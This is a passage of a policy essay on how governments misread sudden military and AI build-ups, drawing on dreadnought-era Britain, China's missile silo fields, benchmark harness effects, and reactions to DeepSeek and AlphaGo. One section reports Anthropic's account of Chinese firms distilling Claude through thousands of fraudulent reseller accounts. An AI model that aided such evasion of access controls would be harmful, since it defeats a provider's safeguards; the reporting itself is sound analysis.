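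A single inspection might have made things worse. An attaché admitted to the Danzig yard in February 1909 would have seen a keel that should not have been there and reported that the rumours were true. He would have had to return several times over the following year to learn that the ship was progressing slowly. Delivery dates and the armour-makers' order books would have settled the matter sooner, but navies guard such records.

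The idea of exchanging information survived the scare. In November 1909 the new German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, was willing to discuss it, but he also wanted each country to promise neutrality if a third power attacked the other. Britain could not promise that without damaging its understandings with France and Russia. In 1910 a new British attaché, Captain Hugh Watson, promoted an exchange so eagerly that the Foreign Office reprimanded him for interfering in politics, according to Seligmann's *Pulling Away from the Precipice* (2024). In April 1911 the two governments agreed to the exchange in principle, according to the Evening Post's *Germany and Britain* (1911). A year later Churchill, who had taken over from McKenna, told the Commons that negotiations were continuing.

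Negotiators could leave the exchange unfinished because the governments had larger disagreements. *Arms Control and the Anglo-German Naval Race before World War I* (Maurer, 1997) explains that British leaders wanted to end the threat posed by the German fleet, while Germany wanted a powerful fleet. Accurate figures could have ended a rumour without changing either aim.

### Three silo fields in China

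In the summer of 2021, American researchers studying commercial satellite images found about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen, in the north-western province of Gansu. Later that summer, the Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* described another field near Hami, 380 kilometres away, where work had begun only in March. In August, Lee's *PLA Likely Begins Construction of an Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silo Site* reported a third field in Inner Mongolia. The Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* gives 229 silos for the first two fields, and Tearline's *A Geospatial Strategy to Locate Future Chinese ICBM Silo Fields* gives 319 for all three.

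Before the discoveries, China had about 20 silos for long-range missiles. The Federation of American Scientists said at the time that China would still lag far behind the United States and Russia even if it doubled or tripled that number, according to the South China Morning Post's *China is building more underground silos for its ballistic missiles*. The new fields multiplied that number by about sixteen. The United States had 450 silos, 400 of which held missiles.

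American intelligence officials had expected China's nuclear arsenal to grow. In May 2019 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency predicted that China would at least double its stockpile of warheads within ten years, and in April 2021 his successor told senators that the growth would probably exceed that. In August 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, the head of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, publicly called the buildup a "strategic breakout", though the silo fields probably surprised him less than they surprised the public. He also urged people to keep searching, according to The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking For More Chinese Missile*.

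One explanation is that China wanted a force that could survive an attack. Arms Control Wonk's *Chinese ICBM Silos* compares the layout at Yumen, where the silos are three kilometres apart, with an American plan to move MX missiles among many shelters so that the Soviet Union would not know which to hit. If China hid 30 missiles among 319 silos, an attacker would have to strike all 319. At two warheads per silo, that would take 638, more than the 400 missiles in American silos could deliver with one warhead each.

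Another explanation is that the silos are meant to help China coerce its neighbours, particularly Taiwan. If Chinese leaders were certain that they could answer any American nuclear attack, they might feel safer using conventional forces against the island and expect Washington to hesitate before intervening.

China might also want to match the United States. The Defense Intelligence Agency's director said in April 2021 that China probably sought to narrow the gap in quality between its nuclear weapons and America's, and in some respects to match or surpass them. *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao 2024) considers political causes as well as military requirements. A government may want a large arsenal because it expects other governments to respect it for having one.

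These motives can coexist. In *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, Hiim, Fravel and Trøan used Chinese-language sources to study how Chinese experts discuss nuclear strategy. They found growing fear that the United States would use a few nuclear weapons in a regional war. One cause was the American development of lower-yield warheads, which do less damage and so might be easier to use. The other was China's success with ships and conventional missiles, which had moved the regional balance of conventional forces in its favour. A United States that expected to lose a conventional war might be more tempted to use a nuclear weapon.

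Chinese experts think China's conventional strength makes American nuclear use more likely, so they want a larger and better-protected nuclear force. Americans can read that force as cover for an attack on Taiwan. The Chinese government could therefore have dug the silos either out of fear or to prepare for conquest. The study is good evidence of what Chinese experts worried about in print, but those experts may not have made the decision to build.

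### What Beijing's silence did

Months after the discoveries, the Chinese government had neither confirmed nor denied that the sites were missile silos, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction*. Outsiders could count the holes but not the missiles, so the same images were consistent with a wide range of forces. If one silo in ten held a missile with a single warhead, the fields would add about 32 warheads. If every silo held a missile with three, they would add 957. People could choose the high figure if they feared a bid for parity, or the low one if they believed in the shell game.

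China's silence did not favour either reading, because a country that hides a few missiles among many silos cannot reveal which ones are empty, and a country building towards parity may prefer not to announce it until it has finished. China had also kept its nuclear forces secret for decades when they were small. Hesser reports in *A Dragon in Sheep's Clothing* that the Chinese Communist Party dismisses requests to explain the gap between its modest declarations and its growing forces, or calls the concern a misinterpretation. Zhao describes Chinese officials as insisting that the two countries stabilise their political relationship before they discuss nuclear weapons. If so, China would explain its forces only after relations had improved, when an explanation would be less needed.

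China could have narrowed the range without giving up the protection of a shell game by revealing how many missiles it had while keeping their location secret. American planners intended to do this with the MX missile. They wanted to hide 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters and let Soviet satellites check from time to time that there were no more than 200, though the United States never built the system.

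Later American estimates have ruled out the smallest forces. In its annual reports, the Defense Department put the Chinese stockpile in the low 200s in 2020 and above 600 in mid-2024, and it expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The December 2025 report said China had probably put missiles in more than 100 of the new silos. That leaves about two-thirds of them empty, either because the work is unfinished or because China intends to leave some empty. China does not confirm these figures, and they come from the government whose interpretation of the silos they would support. A stockpile of 1,000 warheads would still be far smaller than the American one of roughly 3,700, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that China only wanted to hide its existing force better.

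Ellis (2025), in *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China*, accepts that for several decades China's forces looked consistent with a purely defensive strategy, and traces the alarm in Washington to developments since the late 2010s. That earlier restraint could support opposite conclusions, either that China is reacting to a new danger or that it was waiting until it could afford a larger force.

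### Information that would have helped

In 1909, British officials observed German battleship building accurately but wrongly predicted what would follow. They needed facts about its pace, such as delivery dates and repeated reports on the same hulls. Facts about the pace of AI progress would similarly help to distinguish a theft of model weights from a crash programme, since a thief's progress would probably slow after the first gain.

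In 2021 the Americans were broadly right that Chinese nuclear forces were about to grow, but they could have learned little about China's purpose from the pace of growth. A declared ceiling on missiles and warheads that outsiders could check would have helped them distinguish a limited retaliatory force from an attempt at parity. But even a complete list of warheads would not have shown whether the force was meant for retaliation or as a shield for a war over Taiwan, because missiles that can survive an American attack serve both purposes. To learn that, American officials would have needed evidence about Chinese plans for Taiwan, such as preparations for an invasion.

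Neither government under suspicion provided this information when it mattered, so the two cases cannot show that disclosure works. They show only which questions the governments would have had to answer. They also cannot show how often a sudden build-up is a false alarm. Only one of the two was a false alarm, but historians and journalists write about build-ups that frighten people. The British attachés' startling reports on German shipyards between 1905 and 1908 caused no crisis and are known mainly because a crisis came later. Estimating how often peaceful states make sudden gains would require a list that includes the gains nobody worried about.

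The harm done by the misreading is also uncertain. Sondhaus argues that Britain's commitment to winning the naval race made war with Germany inevitable. The historian Zara Steiner, whose view he disputes, traced Britain's entry into the war to diplomacy and gave the navies a smaller role. China has not yet had to decide whether to use the missiles in its new silos as cover for other actions.

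## Why AI progress can look sudden and unexplained

In 1909 the British could at least be sure that a keel in a Danzig shipyard was the start of a battleship. An analyst tracking a rival's AI usually sees only a finished result, such as a higher test score. At least eight things could have caused that result, and most of them could happen without a government plan.

| What happened | What an outsider would see first | What would probably follow |
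|---|---|---|
| The government runs a crash programme | A large gain, and perhaps scientists who stop publishing or chips that go to a few guarded sites | More large gains |
| A developer uses much more compute | A bigger, costlier model, some months after new data centres and chip purchases | More gains for as long as the compute keeps growing |
| A developer finds a better training method | A gain with no new hardware to explain it | Other developers catch up as the method spreads |
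| A developer distils a stronger foreign model | A model that comes close to the foreign one and shares some of its habits | Gains that trail the foreign company's releases |
| Someone steals a foreign model's weights | A model that matches the foreign one at once, odd mistakes included | Slower gains, because the thief has to make the next ones |
| A company releases a model it has long held back | Many months of progress in one day | Little until the next release |
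| A test goes from nearly impossible to solvable | A steep rise on that test and little change on others | A score that levels off near the top |
| Someone changes the test set-up | A higher score from a model that has not changed | The old score again if testers go back to the old set-up |

The causes overlap, since a government running a crash programme would also buy compute, look for better methods and perhaps steal. A new method, a theft and a well-hidden crash programme are also hard to tell apart at first, because each looks like a large gain that outsiders can't explain. The differences in the last column take months to appear, and a thief can obscure them by training the stolen model further.

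Government announcements about speeding up AI development rarely identify the cause of a particular gain. According to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, the American defence secretary signed an AI strategy in January 2026 which held that moving too slowly was now riskier than moving imperfectly. American intelligence agencies believe that Beijing aims to become the leading AI power by 2030. Both policies apply whether or not a surprising gain occurs. They are a reason to start with a higher estimate that the rival has a crash programme, but they are not evidence that such a programme produced the latest score.

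### New methods and delayed releases

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than three dozen tests into a single index of ability, using at least four tests for each model. On 11 September 2024 the highest score was 130.0. The next day OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and the highest score rose to 136.6. Epoch AI estimates that models of the older kind were improving by about 6 points a year, so the gain from the new method equalled more than a year of progress. A foreign official unaware of the method might have attributed the gain to a huge secret effort. The Chinese company DeepSeek gained just as much that winter between two models it released less than a month apart.

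Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It noted that the change roughly coincided with reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. Developers were also adding compute, so reinforcement learning may not be the whole cause.

Steady research appears as a series of jumps because developers release models at intervals. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, scored 151.0 on the index with its April 2026 model and 157.3 with its July model, a gain nearly twice as fast as that of the leading models. But the index's margins of error are several points wide, so at the extremes the gain could have been as small as 2 points or as large as 10.

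A company can also have a better model than the one it sells. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. The blogger thezvi points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the estimate concerned an internal model, not the newly released Mythos 5.2. METR had also tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version customers got. thezvi considers the internal and released models reasonably close in ability, so the hidden gap was probably small, but outsiders know about it only because Anthropic gave METR access.

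### Two measures of the same months

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The score compares how many actions an AI and a person need on each level. When the test came out in March 2026, the best official score was 0.51 per cent (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

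An analyst watching only that test would have seen one of the steepest rises in the history of AI. On Epoch AI's index, progress over the same spring and summer looks ordinary. The record rose from 158.6 in early March to 162.5 in June, and no model had beaten it by early August. That is a pace of under 10 points a year, compared with the usual 14. Astra came out after those figures, but the two measures had diverged before its release.

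| Model | Released in 2026 | Official ARC-AGI-3 score | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April | 0.4% | 158.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7.8% | 161.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.2% | 161.6 |

Claude Opus 5 scored almost four times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol on the games, but the two models were half a point apart on the index, where both scored below the June record.

AI progress can look sudden partly because a test score can jump when the underlying ability improves only moderately. Suppose a puzzle takes 50 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes about 0.5 per cent of such puzzles, while one that is right 99 per cent of the time finishes about 60 per cent. ARC-AGI-3 does not work exactly like this, because it also counts how efficiently the model plays. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a "binary-like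 pattern" in the results of leading models, which generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works. A model's score on a game can therefore go from almost nothing to almost full marks.

Designers of such tests also choose tasks that current models fail, so scores on a new test start near zero and any change is upwards. The index rises more smoothly because it combines tests that models have almost mastered with tests they have barely begun to solve, so the jumps partly average out.

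The smooth line is not necessarily more accurate. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing two models at 130 and 150, so the size of a point is arbitrary, and steady gains in points could accompany very uneven gains in what a government can do with the models. ARC Prize, which runs the games, thinks Astra was a real "step-function change" in ability. It also warns that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

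Later results give reason for caution about both measures. In November 2026, Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of them, including the two that by then led Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

### One model, two scores

ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. A harness passes the model each new screen, sends the model's moves to the game, and determines how much of the past the model can still see.

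With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The other harness preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI built for its own models. The higher score cost about $19,000 to produce, compared with $26,000 for the lower one. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the second harness.

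In July, OpenAI complained about the standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest part of the record of play once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI switched on two settings that prevent this, Sol's score on the public practice games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in test conditions that flatter its products, but ARC Prize later adopted both kinds of harness for its leaderboard.

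Others report larger effects. Zeng and colleagues built a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan moves. They report about 99 per cent on the public games with two Anthropic models that came out before Astra, and 95 per cent with Sol. Strands Agents, which makes its own harness, claims 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5, against an official score of 30.16. ARC Prize had not verified the figures from Zeng and colleagues, who also reran low-scoring games with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. If the claims are even roughly right, though, models that people were using in July already had much of the ability that seemed to arrive in September.

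News reports widely compared Astra's score of 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. The two models came out less than two months apart. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the scores came from different harnesses, and acknowledges that TNW had printed the comparison without saying so. The reported gain was 92 points, but it falls to 55 when both models use the standard harness. Astra was therefore much better than Sol at these games, but the change of harness made the gap look larger. ARC Prize published and labelled both conditions, so anyone could check. If a foreign laboratory had announced only the higher number, analysts elsewhere would have had to guess how much of the gain came from the model.

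### What a foreign government cannot see

Battleships and missile silos are hard to hide because they are large, take a long time to build and have few other uses. Trevor Dawson could see a keel from the ice, and researchers with commercial satellite images could count Chinese silos. A large data centre is just as visible from above, but the images don't show whether it is training a new model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. Developers seldom publish how much compute a particular leading model took, and they can rent machines in other countries. An analyst might estimate a rival's total compute quite well and still not know whether a tenth or a half of it went into the model that surprised her.

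Changes in method are even harder to see from outside. OpenAI tripled a score by changing two settings, and an engineer who moves to another company can take the idea behind a new training method with her. A company may also not notice that its model has been stolen, because copying the weights leaves the original file in place.

Developers can also keep finished models private. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China operates models that are not public, so it may be closer to the United States, or further behind, than published comparisons suggest. Chinese officials have the same difficulty judging the progress of American companies.

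Outsiders can inspect a public AI model more closely than a naval attaché could inspect a German dreadnought. Anyone can ask the model questions, and if its developer publishes the weights, foreign engineers can study its internal workings. This gives outsiders a good idea of what the model can do, but they learn less about where its abilities came from and almost nothing about any better model the developer may be running internally.

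Outsiders also get less warning. German dreadnoughts took years to build, so British ministers had time to find out that their forecast was wrong. With AI, the first visible sign is often the finished product. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that AI's opacity and speed make intentions hard to verify, leading to fear of strategic miscalculation as well as accidents.

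### Putting a hidden theft into the calculation

The earlier example used Bayes' rule to estimate whether a rival was aggressive, and an analyst can use the same rule to estimate what caused the rival's gain. The numbers here are again invented. Before the jump, she thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that the rival has a crash programme, a 20 per cent chance that it has stolen a leading model without the owner noticing, and a 65 per cent chance that it is making only ordinary progress, which here covers every other cause in the list. She estimates that a crash programme or a theft would produce a jump like the one she saw with probability 0.5, and ordinary progress with probability 0.05.

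| Cause | Before the jump | Chance of producing it | Product | After the jump | After the jump, if she never thinks of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 15% | 0.5 | 0.075 | 36% | 70% |
| Ordinary progress | 65% | 0.05 | 0.0325 | 16% | 30% |
| Undetected theft | 20% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 48% | – |

The products add up to 0.2075, and dividing each by that total gives the fifth column. Theft is now the most likely explanation. If she had never considered theft, the first two explanations would have shared all the probability, and a crash programme would have reached 0.075 ÷ 0.1075, or 70 per cent. Leaving out an explanation divides its probability among the others in proportion to their products, and a crash programme gets most of it here because it fits a jump much better than ordinary progress does.

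The result depends heavily on the 20 per cent chance she gave to theft. If she had put theft at 2 per cent and ordinary progress at 83, her estimate for a crash programme would have been 59 per cent with theft on the list and 64 without it, so forgetting theft would hardly have mattered. Nobody can give a reliable figure for theft, because the thefts in question are the ones nobody has noticed.

Ordinary progress deserves as much attention. If new methods, delayed releases and changes of harness gave it a 0.2 chance of producing such a jump, not 0.05, the probability of a crash programme would fall to 25 per cent with the original starting estimates, and ordinary progress would become the most likely cause at 43 per cent. Even an observer who forgot about theft would put the probability of a crash programme at 37 per cent instead of 70.

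Waiting also helps. Suppose half a year passes without another large gain, which has a probability of 0.2 under a crash programme and 0.8 in the other two cases. The analyst who considered theft now gives a crash programme a probability of 12 per cent. The one who did not lowers her estimate from 70 per cent to 37, although she still has the wrong explanation for what happened.

### What a theft implies about the thief

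Stealing a company's most valuable files is a hostile act and may show that the rival's intelligence services are skilled and bold. But it is poor evidence of what the rival's own researchers can do. If a rival a year behind copies the leading model, its best model improves by a year's worth of progress overnight, but its laboratories are no more capable than before.

Stealing is also slight evidence that a country's own programme is weak. A country whose engineers were about to reach the same level would gain less from theft and would still risk sanctions or retaliation if caught. But a strong programme may also steal as insurance or to save money, and the Soviet bomb programme combined spying with an enormous effort at home.

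The thief also has to run the model, and a country with few advanced chips can run fewer copies than the victim can. The stolen model also becomes outdated as the victim's researchers develop newer ones. To keep up, the thief must steal again or learn to build the next model itself.

A stolen model could speed up the thief's AI research. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that a leading model can nearly double the pace of AI research in a company with plenty of compute and staff who know the model well. A thief would probably benefit less, but with even half that benefit, its laboratories would work almost one and a half times as fast as before. An analyst who knew about the theft and expected them to return to their old pace would underestimate them.

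## How Washington and Beijing read each other's AI gains

The analyst in the last calculation gave each of several explanations a probability, but most people who comment on real AI gains settle on one. Some say the rival government planned the gain as part of a hostile strategy, some say someone stole or copied it, some see ordinary progress, and some doubt that the gain is as large as it looks. When the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the United States in the winter of 2024–25, Americans offered all four explanations within a few months.

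### Four explanations for DeepSeek

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model at the level of GPT-4 for $5.6 million, counting only the final training run. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) explains that this challenged common assumptions about what a leading model needs. A month later the company released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 on important tests and was about 27 times cheaper. According to *DeepSeek made it even harder for US AI companies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the chip designer Nvidia lost about $600 billion of its market value on 27 January, a record. Investors suspected that powerful AI might be far cheaper to develop than they had believed.

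Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that people had mistaken an ordinary step for a leap, since the cost of a given level of ability had been falling for years. In figures that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Amodei said that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than GPT-4 and ten times cheaper to use. It had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, far less than the billions that people were comparing with DeepSeek's $5.6 million. He therefore called V3, the DeepSeek model on which R1 was built, "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". According to BGR, Amodei thought V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older and cost a good deal less, though the difference was far smaller than people claimed. In his view, the only new thing was that a Chinese company had been the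 first to show the expected saving.

Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, that many of the people who were surprised had begun paying attention only because the company was Chinese. They had missed the earlier price cuts, so a continuation of the trend looked to them like a break in it. Amodei had a stake in playing down a competitor, and some of his figures came from inside his own company. But anyone who had followed prices for two years could check the trend he described.

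The Brookings Institution commentary *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) also explained the gain without assuming a hostile plan. It said that engineers in China were finding ways to use limited computing resources more efficiently, and that American restrictions on chip sales may have been speeding them up. It concluded that overly broad controls harmed American companies and did little for American leadership, while Amodei concluded that the controls had become even more important.

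The House Select Committee on the CCP, a committee of the US House of Representatives that investigates the Chinese Communist Party, took a much darker view. In April 2025 it published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, whose four main findings combined copying with a hostile plan:

- DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government has designated as a Chinese military company.
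- It altered its answers to fit party propaganda, as Chinese law requires.
- It had very probably used unlawful distillation of leading American models.
- Its model appeared to run on advanced American chips.

Days later, the committee added in *The Select* (2025) that DeepSeek had obtained Nvidia chips through shell companies and other intermediaries, and that its tools had helped Chinese military research institutes write code.

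The first two findings concern what DeepSeek does with its users, and do not help to explain how its model became so good. The other two do bear on the gain, but a company competing for customers would want distilled data and restricted chips as much as a government planning a conflict would. Suppose, generously, that each of the four findings is 1.2 times as likely if the Chinese government planned the gain as if it did not. Together they would roughly double the odds that it did, raising a 20 per cent estimate to 34. That increase is still too large, because DeepSeek probably turned to both distillation and smuggling because it was short of computing power and willing to break rules, so evidence of one adds little to evidence of the other. Military use of the model is also weak evidence, because DeepSeek published R1's weights and an army laboratory could run the model without the company's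 help.

The size of the gain was also in dispute. The committee opened its report by estimating that the American lead was probably about three months, not the often-cited eighteen, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. Someone who accepted both numbers would conclude that China had gained fifteen months on the United States. But the three-month figure came from an unnamed executive in the American AI industry, according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*, and Amodei's estimate was two or three times as long. The committee urged the government to prepare for "strategic surprise" in advanced AI, according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*, although part of the surprise may have come from the eighteen-month estimate being wrong.

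Jack Clark of Anthropic offered the fourth explanation, disbelief. In May 2025 he told an audience that people had over-hyped DeepSeek's abilities and that the company was not a threat, though it might become a closer competitor with unlimited compute. Paul Triolo reports the remark in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), an essay critical of American policy.

| Explanation of DeepSeek's gain | Who gave it | Main evidence | View of chip export controls |
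|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary progress | Amodei | Costs had been falling for years | More important than before |
| Ordinary progress | Brookings | Engineers learned to use less compute | Overly broad controls do harm |
| Copying, within a hostile plan | House Select Committee on the CCP | Distillation, chips, data flows | Expand and enforce them |
| Disbelief | Clark, according to The Cairo Review | DeepSeek lacked compute | His company wanted them kept strict |

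The people in three of the four rows favoured strict controls, although they disagreed about what had happened. Strict controls may be right whatever the explanation, but the pattern also suggests that many of the participants had settled on a policy before R1 appeared. Amodei had argued for stronger controls a few weeks earlier, and he wrote that he did not see DeepSeek "themselves as adversaries", according to NBC DFW. He was worried about the Chinese government, and the new model was not the source of that worry. A Chinese official who saw only the controls could not have told whether their supporters saw R1 as part of a hostile plan, the result of theft or a cheap model that had arrived on schedule.

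### Accusations of copying in 2026

A year later, Anthropic gave a different explanation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's outputs. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which yields training material for a reasoning model. It also had Claude grade answers so that it could use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Using technical records, Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers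 and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff.

Anthropic concluded from this that people who cannot see the copying take the companies' rapid gains as proof that Chinese engineers can innovate their way around export controls, when the gains "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". Like the analyst who never considers theft, these observers mistake the cause of the gains, but they credit ingenuity rather than a crash programme.

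The evidence for the copying is stronger than the evidence for its effect. Anthropic counted requests, which does not show how much the Chinese models improved because of them. DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000 exchanges, under 1 per cent of the total, while MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million. A small number of well-chosen examples can teach a model a good deal, so the low count does not rule out a large effect for DeepSeek, but it makes "significant part" harder to accept for DeepSeek than for MiniMax. Only the Chinese companies could test the effect directly, by training the same model again without Claude's outputs. Anthropic also gave no dates for the DeepSeek traffic, so we cannot tell from its account how DeepSeek made R1.

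Anthropic argued that the copying strengthened the case for export controls, because distillation on this scale still requires advanced chips. That is partly true, since a company needs chips to train on what it has collected. But Anthropic also said that distillation gives a competitor powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them. If so, a company that distils needs fewer chips for the same result, and chip controls hold it back less than they hold back a competitor that doesn't copy.

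Copying is weak evidence of a government's intent. Anthropic warned that foreign laboratories could pass what they extract to military and intelligence services, and some may, but the conduct it described in most detail looks commercial. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, and the timing of the campaign matched the company's public product plans. A firm racing to launch a product would behave that way. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the accusation in Fortune, placed it in a long dispute over the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Anthropic acknowledges that laboratories commonly and legitimately distill their own models, so its complaint concerns the fake accounts and the breach of its terms.

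Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anyone with Anthropic's records could have expected that model to be better at writing software and using tools, the skills MiniMax was copying, while other analysts would have seen the improvement as a sudden jump.

### AlphaGo and the Chinese military

Chinese observers had their own surprise nine years before R1. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, defeated Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players of the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie, and Chinese censors banned websites from broadcasting that match live.

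According to *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017), the Chinese military had usually planned its modernisation by studying other countries' wars, but AlphaGo's success at the game of Go shaped its thinking about AI. The program's first victory led to high-level seminars. Military strategists took it as proof that a machine could handle analysis as complex as a commander's and might even outdo the human mind. Some expected combat to eventually become too fast for people to follow, which would make human control of each decision a weakness. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Science and Technology Commission of China's Central Military Commission, believed that AI would bring a profound military revolution.

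The officers Kania describes were asking what the technology could do in war and whether China could benefit from it, not what the United States intended. But Chinese military researchers did use DeepMind's abilities as a signal of American AI power. Wenquan Xiao's *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI* (2025), a Columbia University dissertation, examines more than 11,000 Chinese military publications and finds a significant increase in those on military AI after AlphaGo, which it calls a "Sputnik moment". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes the dissertation's conclusion that these researchers "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities".

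Xiao measured the increase with the synthetic control method, which compares the real case with a weighted mixture of cases that the event did not affect. The researcher chooses the weights so that the mixture closely follows the real case before the event, and the gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. The method can allow for general growth in Chinese military publishing, but it cannot separate the effect of AlphaGo from that of something else that drew attention to military AI at about the same time. According to The Strategy Bridge's *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare*, Chinese military thinkers were also closely studying American defence projects, including the Third Offset, a Pentagon effort begun in 2014 to keep its advantage through new technology. Some of the increase may therefore have been a response to American military activity, which would have been better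 evidence of American plans than AlphaGo was.

If the Chinese researchers thought the US government had built AlphaGo, they were wrong, but they were right that a state can draw on what its companies make. Patell and Guest note that the Pentagon has since awarded contracts worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They add that an adversary may overestimate such links, and that this mistake could be dangerous even if the real links are weak. The House committee made a similar inference about DeepSeek. The main difference is that a Chinese firm has less room to refuse its government, so an American has better grounds for treating its products as state assets than a Chinese officer has for treating Google's that way.

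AlphaGo, an American company's Go-playing program, prompted Chinese officers to write about intelligent warfare. American analysts such as Kania then read those writings for signs of what the Chinese military intended. Kania warned that the competition might damage strategic stability. Each step was a reasonable response to the one before.

### An American race in print

Chinese readers who suspect a hostile plan can point to more than an AI program's victories. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence. President Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites both as signs that many Americans believe a race is under way. The United States used the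 bomb from the original Manhattan Project within weeks of testing it, so the comparison is unlikely to reassure a Chinese official.

The commission can only make recommendations, however, and the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened chip controls, including by allowing Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A Chinese analyst who considered only the speeches would overestimate how committed the US is to racing.

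Some of the talk also serves the speakers' interests. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook's handling of personal data, the company's head, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to the Senate. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that he told senators that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2026 he was still calling for measures to speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. Rendall and colleagues compare such lobbying with past cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that American-linked actors had constructed almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance.

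In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing, applies Herz's security dilemma to the United States and China. Xiao notes that the United States has tightened export controls on critical technologies, screened foreign investment more strictly, put Chinese firms on a trade blacklist, and declared in its AI plan that it means to win the race. From China's perspective, Xiao writes, these are efforts to contain its AI development, preserve American hegemony and deny China its legitimate right to technological progress.

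Xiao's evidence for hostile intent is almost entirely government policy and includes no American AI model. Policies are better evidence of intent than test scores because governments choose them, though a state seeking only security might have chosen the same policies out of fear of Chinese progress. In a later essay, Xiao traces how American policy moved from treating AI as a general-purpose technology to treating it as a matter of national security. Xiao also observes that both governments judge any proposal to cooperate by whether it helps the other side, even when they agree about the danger.

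If Xiao's account is typical, the two countries make different mistakes. Some Americans inferred a plan from a Chinese gain they had to explain. Chinese scholars started with a plan already in print, and they would tend to see new American models as confirming what they believed. Better information about where a model came from would help correct the American mistake much more than the Chinese one.

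### What published writing reveals about officials

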